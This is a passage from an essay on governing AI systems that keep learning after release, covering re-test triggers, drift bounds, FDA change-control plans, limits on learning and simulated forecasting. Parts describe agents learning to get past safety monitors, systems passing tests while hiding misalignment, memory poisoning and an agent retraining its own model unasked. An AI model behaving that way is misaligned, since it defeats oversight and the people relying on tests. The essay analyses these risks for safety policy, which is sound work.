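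The EU's high-risk rule is the only one that clearly covers all three cases, but it can put the duty on the wrong person. Whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's obligations. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose everyday use of an AI tool gradually leads the tool to discriminate against clients. The insurance agent caused the change without meaning to, and probably couldn't have tested for it.

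### What compute thresholds miss

The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations determine which models, and so which companies, the strictest rules cover, not when a changed model must be re-tested. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but compute is easy to estimate and hard to dispute.

Wilf-Townsend argues that training compute will become a less reliable proxy for what a model can do if models gain abilities through use. A pharmaceutical company or a university laboratory might slowly teach its copy of a model things that make it more useful for building a biological weapon, while another customer's copy, which had the same training compute at release, might learn nothing of the kind.

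Legislators could try to count the later learning too. SB 53 already counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Suppose a model starts at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and each live update uses another 10²². It would reach the threshold after 1,000 updates, or about seven months at Composer's fastest pace. The model would then fall under the law, even though the last update was no more dangerous than the one before. A model that learned the same things by taking notes would never reach the threshold.

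This is less of a problem for the largest developers, whose models may be over the threshold before anyone uses them. It matters more for a smaller model that starts below the threshold and becomes dangerous later. A compute threshold can still serve as a rough first filter, but regulators would need another way to cover such a model.

### Sixty small steps

Even a trigger that measures behaviour directly can fail if it compares the wrong versions. Suppose a company updates its assistant sixty times, and each update raises the share of harmful requests the assistant complies with by 0.1 percentage points, taking it from 1% to 7%. At Composer's fastest pace, the sixty updates would take less than two weeks.

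One possible rule requires a full test whenever a single update raises the rate by at least 0.5 points, but no update does. If the company instead compares each version with the last fully tested one, the fifth update triggers a full test, when the rate reaches 1.5%.

Comparing with the last tested version also makes the change much easier to measure. The number of test prompts needed for each version is roughly

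n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Change in compliance | Updates since the comparison version | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% to 1.1% | 1 | about 163,000 |
| 1.0% to 1.5% | 5 | about 7,700 |
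| 1.0% to 2.0% | 10 | about 2,300 |
| 1.0% to 7.0% | 60 | about 160 |

The company could not realistically run 163,000 prompts every five hours and have people check the results. A smaller test would trigger the rule about single updates mostly by chance, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. With 1,000 prompts per version, the measured rate would jump by half a point or more in about one of every five early updates, although the true change was only a tenth of a point.

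If the company compares the assistant only with its last tested version, small changes can add up, because each new test can move the baseline. Suppose the share of harmful requests the assistant complies with rises from 1% to 1.5%, and the testers approve it because half a point seems like a small change. Another half-point rise, to 2%, triggers the next test, and they approve it for the same reason. After twelve such approvals, the assistant complies with 7% of harmful requests. To prevent this, the company needs to set a fixed ceiling, such as 2%, or always compare the assistant with the version that passed the first gate.

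Anthropic's current trigger could have a similar problem. It compares a new model with every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, and an analysis in a system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) counts. Each model in a series could therefore be only slightly more capable than the one before, and none would need a separate analysis. The periodic reports would still cover these models, which limits how far such a series could go unexamined.

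### Drift bounds, and what to measure

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez proposes a more general version of this rule, called drift bounds. A deployed system would have to stay within a measurable distance of the state that testers examined. If it went further, a new test would start automatically. In the notation introduced earlier, the rule is

D(z₀, z₁) ≤ ε,

where z₀ is the tested state, z₁ is the current state, D is the distance between them and ε is the limit.

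This rule is attractive because nobody has to decide what counts as a version. Barez asks whether a model becomes new after a million conversations or ten million, and points out that there is no natural boundary. A drift bound replaces that question with a measurement, but someone still has to choose the bound, D.

The distance between two sets of weights is easy to compute, but it is a poor measure of safety. For an agent that has learned only through its notes, the distance is zero even if its behavior has changed. Measuring how far a model's refusal direction has rotated is not much better. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, the rotation didn't show whether Mistral had become more or less safe.

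A better choice might be the distance between the answers. For a given request x, one standard measure is the total variation distance,

D(x) = ½ Σ |p(y | z₀, x) − p(y | z₁, x)|,

which adds up the change in probability over every possible answer y. It comes with a strong guarantee. If D(x) is 0.02, the probability of any kind of answer to that request, including a harmful one, has changed by at most two percentage points.

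This measure doesn't distinguish a change of wording from a change of substance. If an assistant starts opening its replies with "Certainly" instead of "Sure", D(x) can approach its maximum of 1 although the advice is the same. Harmless changes would therefore constantly exceed any limit strict enough to protect anyone. Averaging over ordinary requests creates the opposite problem, since a dangerous change that affects one request in 100,000 would hardly move the average.

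That leaves scores on particular behaviours, such as refusing to write malware or keeping patients' records private. Each score needs its own limit, because otherwise an improvement in one could hide a decline in another. This is the most useful version of a drift bound, and it is essentially the rule that caught the sixty small steps. Like any list of tests, though, it covers only the behaviours that are tested. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so a drift bound built from its tests would not have stopped the GPT-4o update.

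Distances between answers could help here if a company used them to decide when to investigate, without setting a fixed limit. When replies to a broad sample of real requests change more than expected, someone can read them and find out why. OpenAI found the goblins in roughly this way, although its search began with users' complaints rather than a measurement. Barez hopes researchers will also learn to check whether the mechanisms behind a behaviour such as refusal have survived the latest updates. He calls this differential interpretability and says mature methods for it don't yet exist.

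Testing a system that learns can also change it. Barez warns that if evaluation never stops, the tests become part of what the system learns from, and it may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Testers can avoid this by copying the system's current state, including its memory, and testing the copy with learning switched off, much as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. This method would not help if the system already recognises tests and behaves better during them.

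### Whose copy to test

A drift bound is simplest when everyone uses the same system. If each user has a separate copy, an average can hide the worst ones. Suppose 999 copies in every 1,000 still comply with 1% of harmful requests, but the other one now complies with all harmful requests. The average rises from 1.0% to about 1.1%, a change that takes 163,000 prompts per version to detect.

Testing copies one by one works better but takes a lot of effort. A tester would need to pick about 3,000 at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the bad copies. Giving each copy 160 prompts, enough to notice one that has gone from 1% to 7%, would take 480,000 prompts per round. That is feasible occasionally with automated tests, but not with expert red-teamers.

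Wilf-Townsend notes that continuously monitoring individual copies could also raise privacy concerns, since a copy that has learned about its user contains information about that person. A provider could reduce the intrusion by running the tests automatically and passing on only the scores, but it couldn't do this for copies that run on users' own computers.

Testing the copies with the most stored memory first would probably work better than choosing copies at random, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that violations became more common as agents' memories grew. A provider could identify those copies by file size, without reading anyone's notes. This would miss some dangerous copies, because one short instruction can change an agent's behaviour as much as a year of correspondence. The provider would therefore still need to test some of the others at random.

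## Approving changes in advance, or forbidding them

With a re-test trigger, a regulator waits until a system has changed and then decides whether the change matters. The regulator can instead approve, before release, how the system may change. In a pre-approved change plan, the developer states which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what counts as a pass. Once the regulator accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without asking again, but it needs new permission for any other change.

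Medical regulators have the most experience with such plans, because hospitals use a great deal of AI and because retraining can improve it.

### Locked and adaptive devices

In the United States, software that reads scans or monitors patients can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise before sale. An algorithm is "locked" if it cannot change after authorisation, and "adaptive" if it keeps learning in use. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked.

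A device whose algorithm is locked can still get worse as patients and scanners change. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after approval, points out that a gradual decline is not a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture it. The manufacturer could retrain the algorithm on data from newer patients, but any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application.

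The FDA suggested a way around this in 2019. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes the proposal, under which a company would list the types of change it planned and explain how it would keep the device safe after making them. The FDA now calls the document containing this information a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance two years later.

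### What a plan must contain

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. A description of modifications lists each planned change, and the FDA recommends keeping the list short and specific. A modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks set in advance. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The August 2025 edition uses the same three parts.

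The FDA gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the manufacturer's plan, a retrained version must give significantly fewer false alarms, and the share of real emergencies it detects must stay within a set margin of the original's. A version that meets both conditions can go straight to hospitals.

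Comparing each version with the original device reveals a large change that has built up over sixty small updates, even if each update looks acceptable next to the one before.

Suppose the retrained software also turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability without applying again, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Similarly, if software that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays learns to spot collapsed lungs, the FDA requires a new application for the new function, even if it is just as accurate as the old one.

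The FDA considers how a company makes a change as well as the result. In another of its examples, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it too would have to apply again. A company that departs from its plan risks having its product seized, and changing the plan generally requires a new application.

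The guidance does allow devices to learn in use. A plan can propose updates that software installs automatically, and it can let devices in different hospitals change differently. The manufacturer must say how often it expects updates and which local conditions justify a local change. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests limiting how far the device may change and recommends discussing the proposal with the agency first. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or new uses.

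### One device through an update

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version, which analysed only CT scans, together with a plan for changing it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve, used the plan to release a second version, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the software uses the first version instead.

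The plan required version 2 to meet the same targets as the original device. It had to detect more than 30% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 80% of those without it (its specificity). It also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, meaning no more than ten percentage points worse. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

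| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 detected the disease in 37 of the 83 patients who had it, three more than version 1. Both intervals include zero, so the study doesn't establish that version 2 is better. But the plan required only evidence that version 2 was not much worse, and the lower end of each interval is well above −10.

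A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that any decline is smaller than a set margin. If the sample is small, the confidence interval is wide and likely to cross that margin, in which case the update fails. An ordinary test for deterioration is likely to miss a real decline when the sample is small, so a bad update can pass.

The margin was generous, though, because a fall of ten points from 41% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients version 1 found. The 300 patients were also the ones IMVARIA had used to get version 1 authorised, and their records date from 2005 to 2018. Reusing them allows a direct comparison of the two versions, but it can't show how either performs on today's patients. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

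This is a good example of a pre-approved change, but Fibresolve doesn't learn from the patients it helps to diagnose. IMVARIA designed version 2, trained it on its existing development data, tested it and locked it again.

### How many plans exist?

Few manufacturers have used the new route. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

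*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) had plans. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because if both were right, only 15 plans would be left for 2023 and 2025 combined. The studies used different samples and may have identified plans differently. By either count, most manufacturers still choose to apply again or leave the device unchanged.

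Neither count shows how many plans, if any, allow devices to learn while in use. Public documents may not answer this either, because Dabek and colleagues found all four elements they looked for in only 72% of plans. *AEGIS* reports that marketed devices are still generally locked, although the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 by June 2026. Experience with medical devices is therefore decent evidence that a regulator can approve planned retraining in advance, but hardly any evidence about systems that update themselves.

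### The EU's version

The AI Act similarly exempts changes to high-risk systems that the provider determined in advance. This exemption applies well beyond medicine, unlike the FDA's guidance.

The Act specifies much less than the FDA does about what the provider must write down. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't state how much detail the description of future changes needs. A company that retrains its hiring software every year might write only that it will do so. It might instead give an assessor something to check by naming the data it will use, setting a limit on how far results may shift for each demographic group, and promising to keep the old version if the new one exceeds that limit.

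Because the high-risk duties face postponement, there is little practice to show which description would be enough. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) notes that the United States leaves such questions to specialised agencies. The FDA can therefore write examples about ventilators and feeding tubes, while the AI Act has to cover many industries with one sentence.

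The exemption doesn't help general-purpose models, but they don't need it, because a provider's own updates never create a new model that would need fresh approval.

### Would a plan work for a general-purpose model?

Fibresolve answers one question, and surgical pathology was available to help establish the right answer for 94.7% of the patients in the study. Two error rates describe most of what a regulator needs to know about it. A general-purpose assistant, by contrast, writes code, explains contracts and comforts the bereaved. Nobody has a complete list of its tasks, and many of them have no agreed right answer.

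Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that when a system learns a few well-defined tasks, developers can test it on all of them after every step. Developers cannot do this for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user, because the number of tasks and the number of copies both grow.

The FDA's rule on new abilities would also work poorly for general-purpose models. It works for a feeding-tube checker because such a device rarely becomes good at something else by accident. Language models often gain unplanned abilities, since training on one subject can improve performance on another. If each of these required a new application, the developer would have to apply continually.

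The best reply is that a plan could cover only named hazards, such as writing malware, helping with biological weapons or leaking private records, rather than everything the model does. A regulator would then approve a way of updating the model that keeps these hazards within limits, and leave customers to judge how well the model handles contracts.

A plan for Composer, Cursor's coding model, might permit retraining on user sessions but require Cursor to test each checkpoint on 2,000 requests for malware. Cursor could release a checkpoint only if the test showed with 95% confidence that it complies with fewer than 2% of such requests. If the checkpoint complied with 20 of the 2,000, the upper limit on its true rate would be about 1.5%, and it would pass. If it complied with two of only 200, the measured rate would still be 1%, but the upper limit would be about 3.1%, and it would fail. New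 tools or a new kind of memory would fall outside the plan and need separate approval.

The plan needs far fewer prompts than measuring each small step would, because it involves checking only that the total stays under a fixed limit.

Frequent updates create a statistical problem of their own. Suppose a checkpoint's true rate is exactly 2%, so that it should fail. It still has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If Cursor tested 20 such checkpoints independently, the chance that at least one would pass is

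1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts or demand stronger evidence as attempts accumulate. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* studies approval rules that control errors over a whole series of updates while the data keep changing. It also warns that a method can nearly match the best available series of updates and still perform badly if all the available updates are poor. For that reason, a plan needs an absolute limit on poor performance as well as a comparison with the available updates.

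The more serious objection is that someone has to name the hazards in advance. A plan written before the GPT-4o update would probably have omitted sycophancy, as OpenAI's launch tests did. Hazards can also conflict. A model could meet a limit on malware by refusing almost everything, so the plan would also need a limit on needless refusals.

Expert red-teaming is also too slow to repeat on every update. The plan could schedule it monthly and restrict what the model learns in between, but a dangerous ability could still appear before the next round.

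For an agent that learns by taking notes, a plan could specify which sources it may save from and how large its memory may grow. Testers could then examine the agent with a realistic memory of the maximum size, where Al-Tawaha and colleagues' results suggest it would perform worst. This testing would catch gradual decline better than deliberate poisoning, because a memory within the size limit could still contain a harmful instruction.

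In all of these cases, someone outside the company has to be able to reject the plan. The FDA can reject a manufacturer's plan, and can act against a manufacturer that ignores its plan. California's SB 53 lets each developer define a substantial change for itself, so nobody outside the company would have to approve a plan written under that law.

### Limiting how a system can learn

A plan governs what the developer does. Developers can also build limits into the learning itself, so that some changes can't happen or can only be small.

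In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests keeping a system's safeguards separate from the parts that learn. This is hard to do within a single model, and Guo and colleagues' model lost some of its safety training even with their protective method.

Putting the safeguard outside the model is easier. *RADE*, the proposal for controlling deployed language models, gives the example of a customer service assistant that may draft an explanation of a refund but can't issue the refund without a separate check. The assistant could learn from every customer while the check stayed fixed. This works well for actions a company can list, such as payments and deletions, but helps less when the words themselves are harmful, as with bad medical advice.

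The safeguard also has to stay hidden from the agent. Subramani and colleagues warn in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* that an agent that sees how a monitor scores its outputs and learns from those scores is in effect training to get past the monitor.

*RADE* would also separate fast learning from slow learning. New facts and preferences would go into a memory outside the model, where an operator can correct them. The weights would change only in response to patterns that proved stable, and each change would have to pass tests of the model's earlier behaviour. A set of rules between the two would govern who can write to the memory, how long items last and how to delete them. This would make weight changes, which are the hardest to reverse, the least frequent, but the proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment.

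Gated adaptation limits how much a system may learn before someone checks it. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest stopping a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where evaluators can reliably predict its behaviour. For instance, an agent might work for a month and then have its memory reset. Subramani and colleagues describe a more selective method, in which the system learns from an output only if a monitor has approved it. They expect this to reduce the system's ability only slightly. It would stop a model from learning from malware it had written, but not from the harmless examples that can also weaken refusals.

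Pacchiardi and colleagues also recommend contractive updates, a term from mathematics. An update rule F is contractive if it brings any two states closer together when both receive the same experience x:

|F(z, x) − F(w, x)| ≤ c |z − w|, where c is less than 1.

Here z and w are the states of two copies of a system, and the vertical bars denote the distance between them. If c is 0.9, each shared experience reduces that distance by at least a tenth. At most 35% of it remains after ten experiences, and almost none after 100. The effects of past chance events fade, which makes the system's long-term behaviour easier to predict.

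The same idea can stop small changes from adding up. Suppose that each of the sixty small updates, besides raising compliance with harmful requests by 0.1 points, also removed a tenth of the rise so far. If r is the current rise in points, the next one is

r′ = 0.9r + 0.1.

This levels off at r = 1, so compliance, which started at 1%, would never exceed 2%, however many updates followed. But the ceiling depends on the size of each push. If an attacker could push by 0.5 points each time, compliance would approach 6%, so the developer would also need to cap individual updates.

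Contraction makes the system forget useful lessons at the same rate. With c at 0.9, a programmer's correction could lose about two-thirds of its effect after ten updates. Pacchiardi and colleagues present contractive updates as a research direction but don't demonstrate them in a general-purpose model. A real model's state is also far more complicated than one number, and the model might still respond differently to a dangerous request in two states that are close together.

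Their last suggestion is a circuit-breaker, which pauses learning or restores an earlier state when a monitor finds that the system has become unpredictable. The FDA similarly asks device makers whether they have criteria for rolling back an update. A circuit-breaker limits how long a fault lasts, but only after something detects it.

### Refusing to release systems that learn

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that all of these limits are voluntary. A stricter policy would keep systems that learn in use away from the public altogether. Medicine largely works this way in practice, since its devices remain locked.

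Subramani and colleagues hope that AI companies will choose a narrower version of this policy. They object only to releasing agents whose updates are unbounded. They find it plausible that a company would keep such an agent mostly internal and give access only to trusted partners working on difficult research. Everyone else would get frequent snapshots of it, released only as fast as the company could test them thoroughly.

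This would preserve much of the benefit. Snapshots released every few weeks would cover recent software libraries, and a readable memory could hold a team's coding conventions. Subramani and colleagues think bounded, readable learning may be enough to automate most white-collar jobs. If they are right, the public would lose fairly little.

Users would still lose something, because a snapshot can't absorb what one company's staff have taught it unless the developer trains on their data, and notes may be a poor substitute for practice. Subramani and colleagues concede that the hardest research might require unbounded changes to the weights. They quote Steven Byrnes, who argues that no model could invent new fields of knowledge, each building on the last, if everything it learned had to stay in its context window. His argument is only about what such work would require, since he doubts that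 language models can do it at all.

A ban on release also lets the company's own staff keep working with the agent. Subramani and colleagues are unsure whether most of the danger would come from inside companies or from public use. If most of it comes from inside, the ban protects the public only from the smaller part of the danger.

Competition makes the policy hard to sustain. Barez calls the pressure towards continual learning immense, because users want assistants that adapt to them and businesses want products that improve with feedback. A company that holds back bears the whole loss itself, while its competitors can sell the better product. Unbounded open-source agents would add to the pressure, and the better they are, the stronger the temptation becomes. A cautious company could forgo gains as modest as Cursor's, but a system that became far better at engineering after six months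 on the job would be much harder to resist.

Even a legal ban would be hard to enforce against users who hold a model's weights, since Fan and colleagues' model needed little computing power to edit itself. An operator could also break the ban unknowingly if their agent retrained its own model without being asked, as Irregular's agent did.

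## Testing how a system develops instead of one version

If companies release systems that learn in use, testers will want to know what those systems are likely to become. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose letting copies of a system learn in a simulation before release, then using the results to forecast how the released copies will change.

### Simulated histories and forecasts

Before releasing CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, its developer might put 300 copies through six simulated months of work. Some would help students, some would help security researchers, and some would face attackers. Each copy would learn the way the real product would, through notes, weight updates or both. Every two weeks the developer would pause the learning, test each copy's abilities and habits, and then resume the learning. The 13 rounds of tests would produce 3,900 results.

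Testers could generate the experiences in three ways. They could write the inputs in advance, which lets them change one condition at a time or imitate an attack. They could use simulated users that react to the system's answers, as real users would. Or they could let the system choose its next step, as an agent does when it picks a tool. The third method is the most realistic for an agent, but Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system that recognises the simulation may explore differently.

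The results would show how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour. They would also be training data for a forecasting monitor. If z is a copy's state, x its inputs and b its behavioural profile, the developer fits a function f so that

f(z_t, x_{t+1}, …, x_{t+h}) ≈ b_{t+h}.

The monitor takes the state in week t and the inputs over the next h weeks, and predicts the profile at the end of that period. For example, it might give a 10% chance that one user's copy of CodeBot will be writing malware on request within a month. About one in ten of the forecasts that give a 10% chance should come true. If forecasts match outcomes at this rate, the developer can use them to decide which copies to inspect or reset.

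Building such a monitor doesn't require understanding the system's internals. Long forecasts are difficult because next month's inputs don't exist yet and depend partly on how the user reacts to CodeBot's answers. Forecasting that far ahead therefore means predicting the user as well as the system.

The simulations mainly guard against drift caused by ordinary use. Such use is common enough for testers to imitate, so they can estimate how often it goes wrong. An attacker who steers a system deliberately chooses inputs that ordinary users rarely produce, so the developer has to notice where one particular copy is heading, which is the main purpose of the forecasts. Simulations can also show how much effort an attacker would need to push a typical copy into dangerous behaviour, and forecasts can catch drift from ordinary use early.

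Developers might reply that they already explore what a model could become by fine-tuning and attacking it before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar, but say current practice ignores how each copy is actually used.

### What experiments have tested so far

No experiment appears to have tested the whole proposal yet, but several from 2026 have tested parts of it.

*AhaBench* (2026) has an agent run a business for a simulated year and measures the whole path as well as the final balance. This is close to the kind of history Pacchiardi and colleagues have in mind, though the benchmark measures ability rather than safety. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) follows agents that save memories or write themselves new skills through long streams of tasks, and examines how much the results depend on chance and task order.

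*SEABench* (2026) compared the safety of the same agents with and without learning from experience. They failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) with it and 833 (24%) without it. In 514 cases only the experienced agent failed, and in 242 only the inexperienced one did. Experience seems to have removed some failures while adding about twice as many, although chance probably explains part of both figures. The cases came from a stress test, so the rates don't apply to everyday use.

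There is also some evidence for testing at short intervals. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every five training steps as they learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs where emergent misalignment appeared, stopping beforehand would have kept at least 90% of the coding skill. A single test at the end of training would not have shown that this was possible.

Forecasting has had some success too. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted whether fine-tuning on a given dataset would make a model more deceptive, sycophantic or otherwise misaligned. A language model reads the data and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how common the failure is and how prone the model was to it before fine-tuning.

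Given one case where a failure emerged and one where it didn't, the method picked out the failure about 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the best leading model was right 65% of the time when asked directly. The method was tested on stronger models than those it had learned from, which is how a developer would need to use it. But when it had to give a yes or no answer for each case in an evenly balanced set, it was wrong about 30% of the time. It could also read the whole dataset in advance, which nobody can do with the conversations CodeBot will have next month.

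### When small differences grow

A forecast is useful only if similar copies with similar experiences develop in similar ways. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that they may not. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, which is why nobody can forecast the weather months ahead even though the physics is well understood.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the same mathematics to a model generating text. If the growth rate Λ is positive, an early error of size δ becomes roughly

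δe^(ΛK)

after K more tokens. The same formula could describe weeks of learning. Suppose the error in a forecast of how often CodeBot will comply with malware requests doubles every week. If the first measurement is wrong by 0.1 percentage points, the forecast will be wrong by 6.4 points after six weeks. Measuring ten times more precisely would gain only about three more weeks.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) found something similar within a single chain of reasoning. After a tiny disturbance to the model's internal state, the disturbed and undisturbed runs at first produced the same tokens, and the difference between their internal states could even shrink. Once the runs produced different tokens, they diverged quickly.

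However, two copies of CodeBot could word every refusal differently and still refuse the same requests. It is unknown whether months of learning would amplify small differences in the behaviour that matters for safety.

Even if they did, the simulations could still be informative. We can use a climate record to estimate the chance of rain on a day in March, but not to predict whether it will rain next 14 March. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a system with some randomness can likewise settle into stable long-run statistics whatever state it started from. A developer might then learn that about 1% of copies go wrong, which would help it decide whether to release the product, but not which copies to reset.

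### End states the simulation never reaches

A system may also have several stable end states, which mathematicians call attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a Hopfield network, an early kind of neural network that stores patterns. From any starting point, the network settles into one of these patterns, and someone who watches this happen learns nothing about the others.

Stored memory could work in a similar way, because what an agent has already saved affects what it retrieves and saves next. Suppose CodeBot notes that people who object to a refusal are usually professionals. The next time someone objects, it gives in, the user is pleased, and CodeBot saves another note confirming the first. A copy that never wrote the original note might never develop this habit, and the simulation might include only copies like that.

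*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) studies language models talking to themselves. From the same opening, each model's conversations moved towards an end state characteristic of that model, and repeated runs reached similar ones. This consistency could mislead a tester, because runs from similar starting points may keep reaching the same end state and miss others. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) cautions that an apparently stable end state can also be an artefact of sampling or of the prompt. Both papers concern text that a model generates in a loop, so they are only indirect evidence about systems that learn for months.

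Simulation is therefore much better at proving danger than at proving safety. If one simulated CodeBot starts writing malware, the developer knows that it can happen. If n independent copies all behave well, the true chance of a bad history could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 good histories this limit is 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 bad copies among a million users. That figure assumes that real users resemble the simulated ones, but attackers don't, and they can search for the inputs that the testers left out. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the behaviour an attack causes may last long after the attack has ended.

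Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that general-purpose systems that learn may never be predictable enough for this kind of testing, but they say that only experiments can settle the question. They want evaluators to start with today's systems, and developers to prefer designs that keep learning predictable, such as contractive updates.

### Why not test every copy?

A developer could avoid forecasting by testing each copy as it changes. Suppose one million people have a personal copy of an assistant, and a test costs $10. Testing every copy weekly would cost

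1,000,000 × $10 × 52 = $520 million a year.

That is $520 per user a year, more than twice what a $20 monthly subscription brings in. If half the world's adults had a personal assistant, as in one of Chan's scenarios, testing would cost about $1.5 trillion a year. Cheaper tests would help, but the $10 figure already assumes automation, since it would not pay for an hour of an expert's time.

Testing a random sample of 3,000 copies each week would cost only about $1.6 million a year. This would work well for detecting changes that affect many copies, such as a general weakening of refusals, but badly for rare ones. If ten of the million copies had become dangerous, a week's sample would have about a 3% chance of including any of them. With a fresh sample each week, the developer would need about 23 weeks to have a 50% chance of finding one.

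A good forecasting monitor would make sampling more efficient, because testers could concentrate on the copies with the highest predicted risk of going wrong. They would still need to test some copies at random, since the monitor would be least reliable for histories unlike those in the simulation.

### Fabricating months of memory

A simulated history is useful only if it resembles a real one. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues cite Alex Mallen's point that making a large artificial memory is much easier than making a realistic one. A real memory contains chains of cause and effect. For example, an agent might learn in March that a supplier is unreliable, so it changes its ordering in April and has to explain the result to a manager in June. Testers could fill a memory with thousands of separate notes without creating any such chain.

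Replaying real records, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with the Enron emails, solves part of the problem. But the people in those records can't react to what the agent does. If CodeBot gives a user bad advice, the recorded user carries on as if the advice had been good. Simulated users can react, but they may be more patient or more predictable than real people.

Testers could instead examine real copies at intervals after release, which guarantees realistic memories but is expensive and finds problems only after users have been exposed to them. Subramani and colleagues also note that companies may simply test without realistic memories and hope the results carry over. They expect such tests to be less reliable than today's, but are cautiously optimistic that the tests will be good enough when memories are readable text and the amount of change is bounded. However, Al-Tawaha and colleagues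 found that agents with plain text memories became less safe as those memories grew, which is a reason for doubt.

### When a system learns from its tests

Barez worries that a system may learn to pass its tests. Chan considers this worry most serious when the feedback is implicit. If CodeBot learns from whether users seem satisfied, a tester who politely ends the conversation after a refusal rewards CodeBot for refusing that tester.

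Pausing learning during each test prevents this direct effect, but the developer's response to the results can have a similar effect. When a copy fails, the developer will probably train it to do better. *Alignment Forecasting* points out that repeated safety training can fit a model to the particular tests that revealed the failures, and may teach it to hide its misalignment. Resetting the copies that fail causes a milder version of the same problem, because the remaining copies include some that are good only at passing the tests.

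Testers can make this harder by keeping some tests secret and never training against them. Chan also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after those laws change. Testers can generate endless new pairs of cases without knowing the right answer to either. But a model that helped with malware in both cases would pass. Chan also says nobody had yet applied the method to systems that keep learning.

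### Checking whether refusal survives

Another approach is to look inside the model. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez compares ordinary testing to a driving test for a car that rebuilds its own engine afterwards, and suggests checking whether the brakes are still connected. If researchers had identified, say, the 50 internal features that produce refusals, a developer could check them after every batch of updates. This could take much less work than trying thousands of prompts, and it might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed.

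The idea depends on refusal having a stable, identifiable mechanism, and recent work suggests that refusal often lacks one. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, searched three models for refusal circuits, small sets of neurons that can produce refusals on their own. The circuits they found contained less than 1% of each model's parameters, and disabling them almost eliminated refusals. But when they repeated the search on the same version of a model, the circuits shared only 26% of their parts on average. The circuits also shifted as safety training continued. A developer watching one circuit would therefore struggle to interpret a partial change in it.

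Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found a similar problem with the refusal direction in their Llama model. Before any updates, removing this direction from the model's internal activity eliminated 69% of its refusals. After training on safe answers, the model refused almost every harmful test request, but removing the direction eliminated only 6% of refusals. The model had become safer, but its refusals now depended mostly on something else. A monitor trained on the old direction could easily have mistaken this change for damage.

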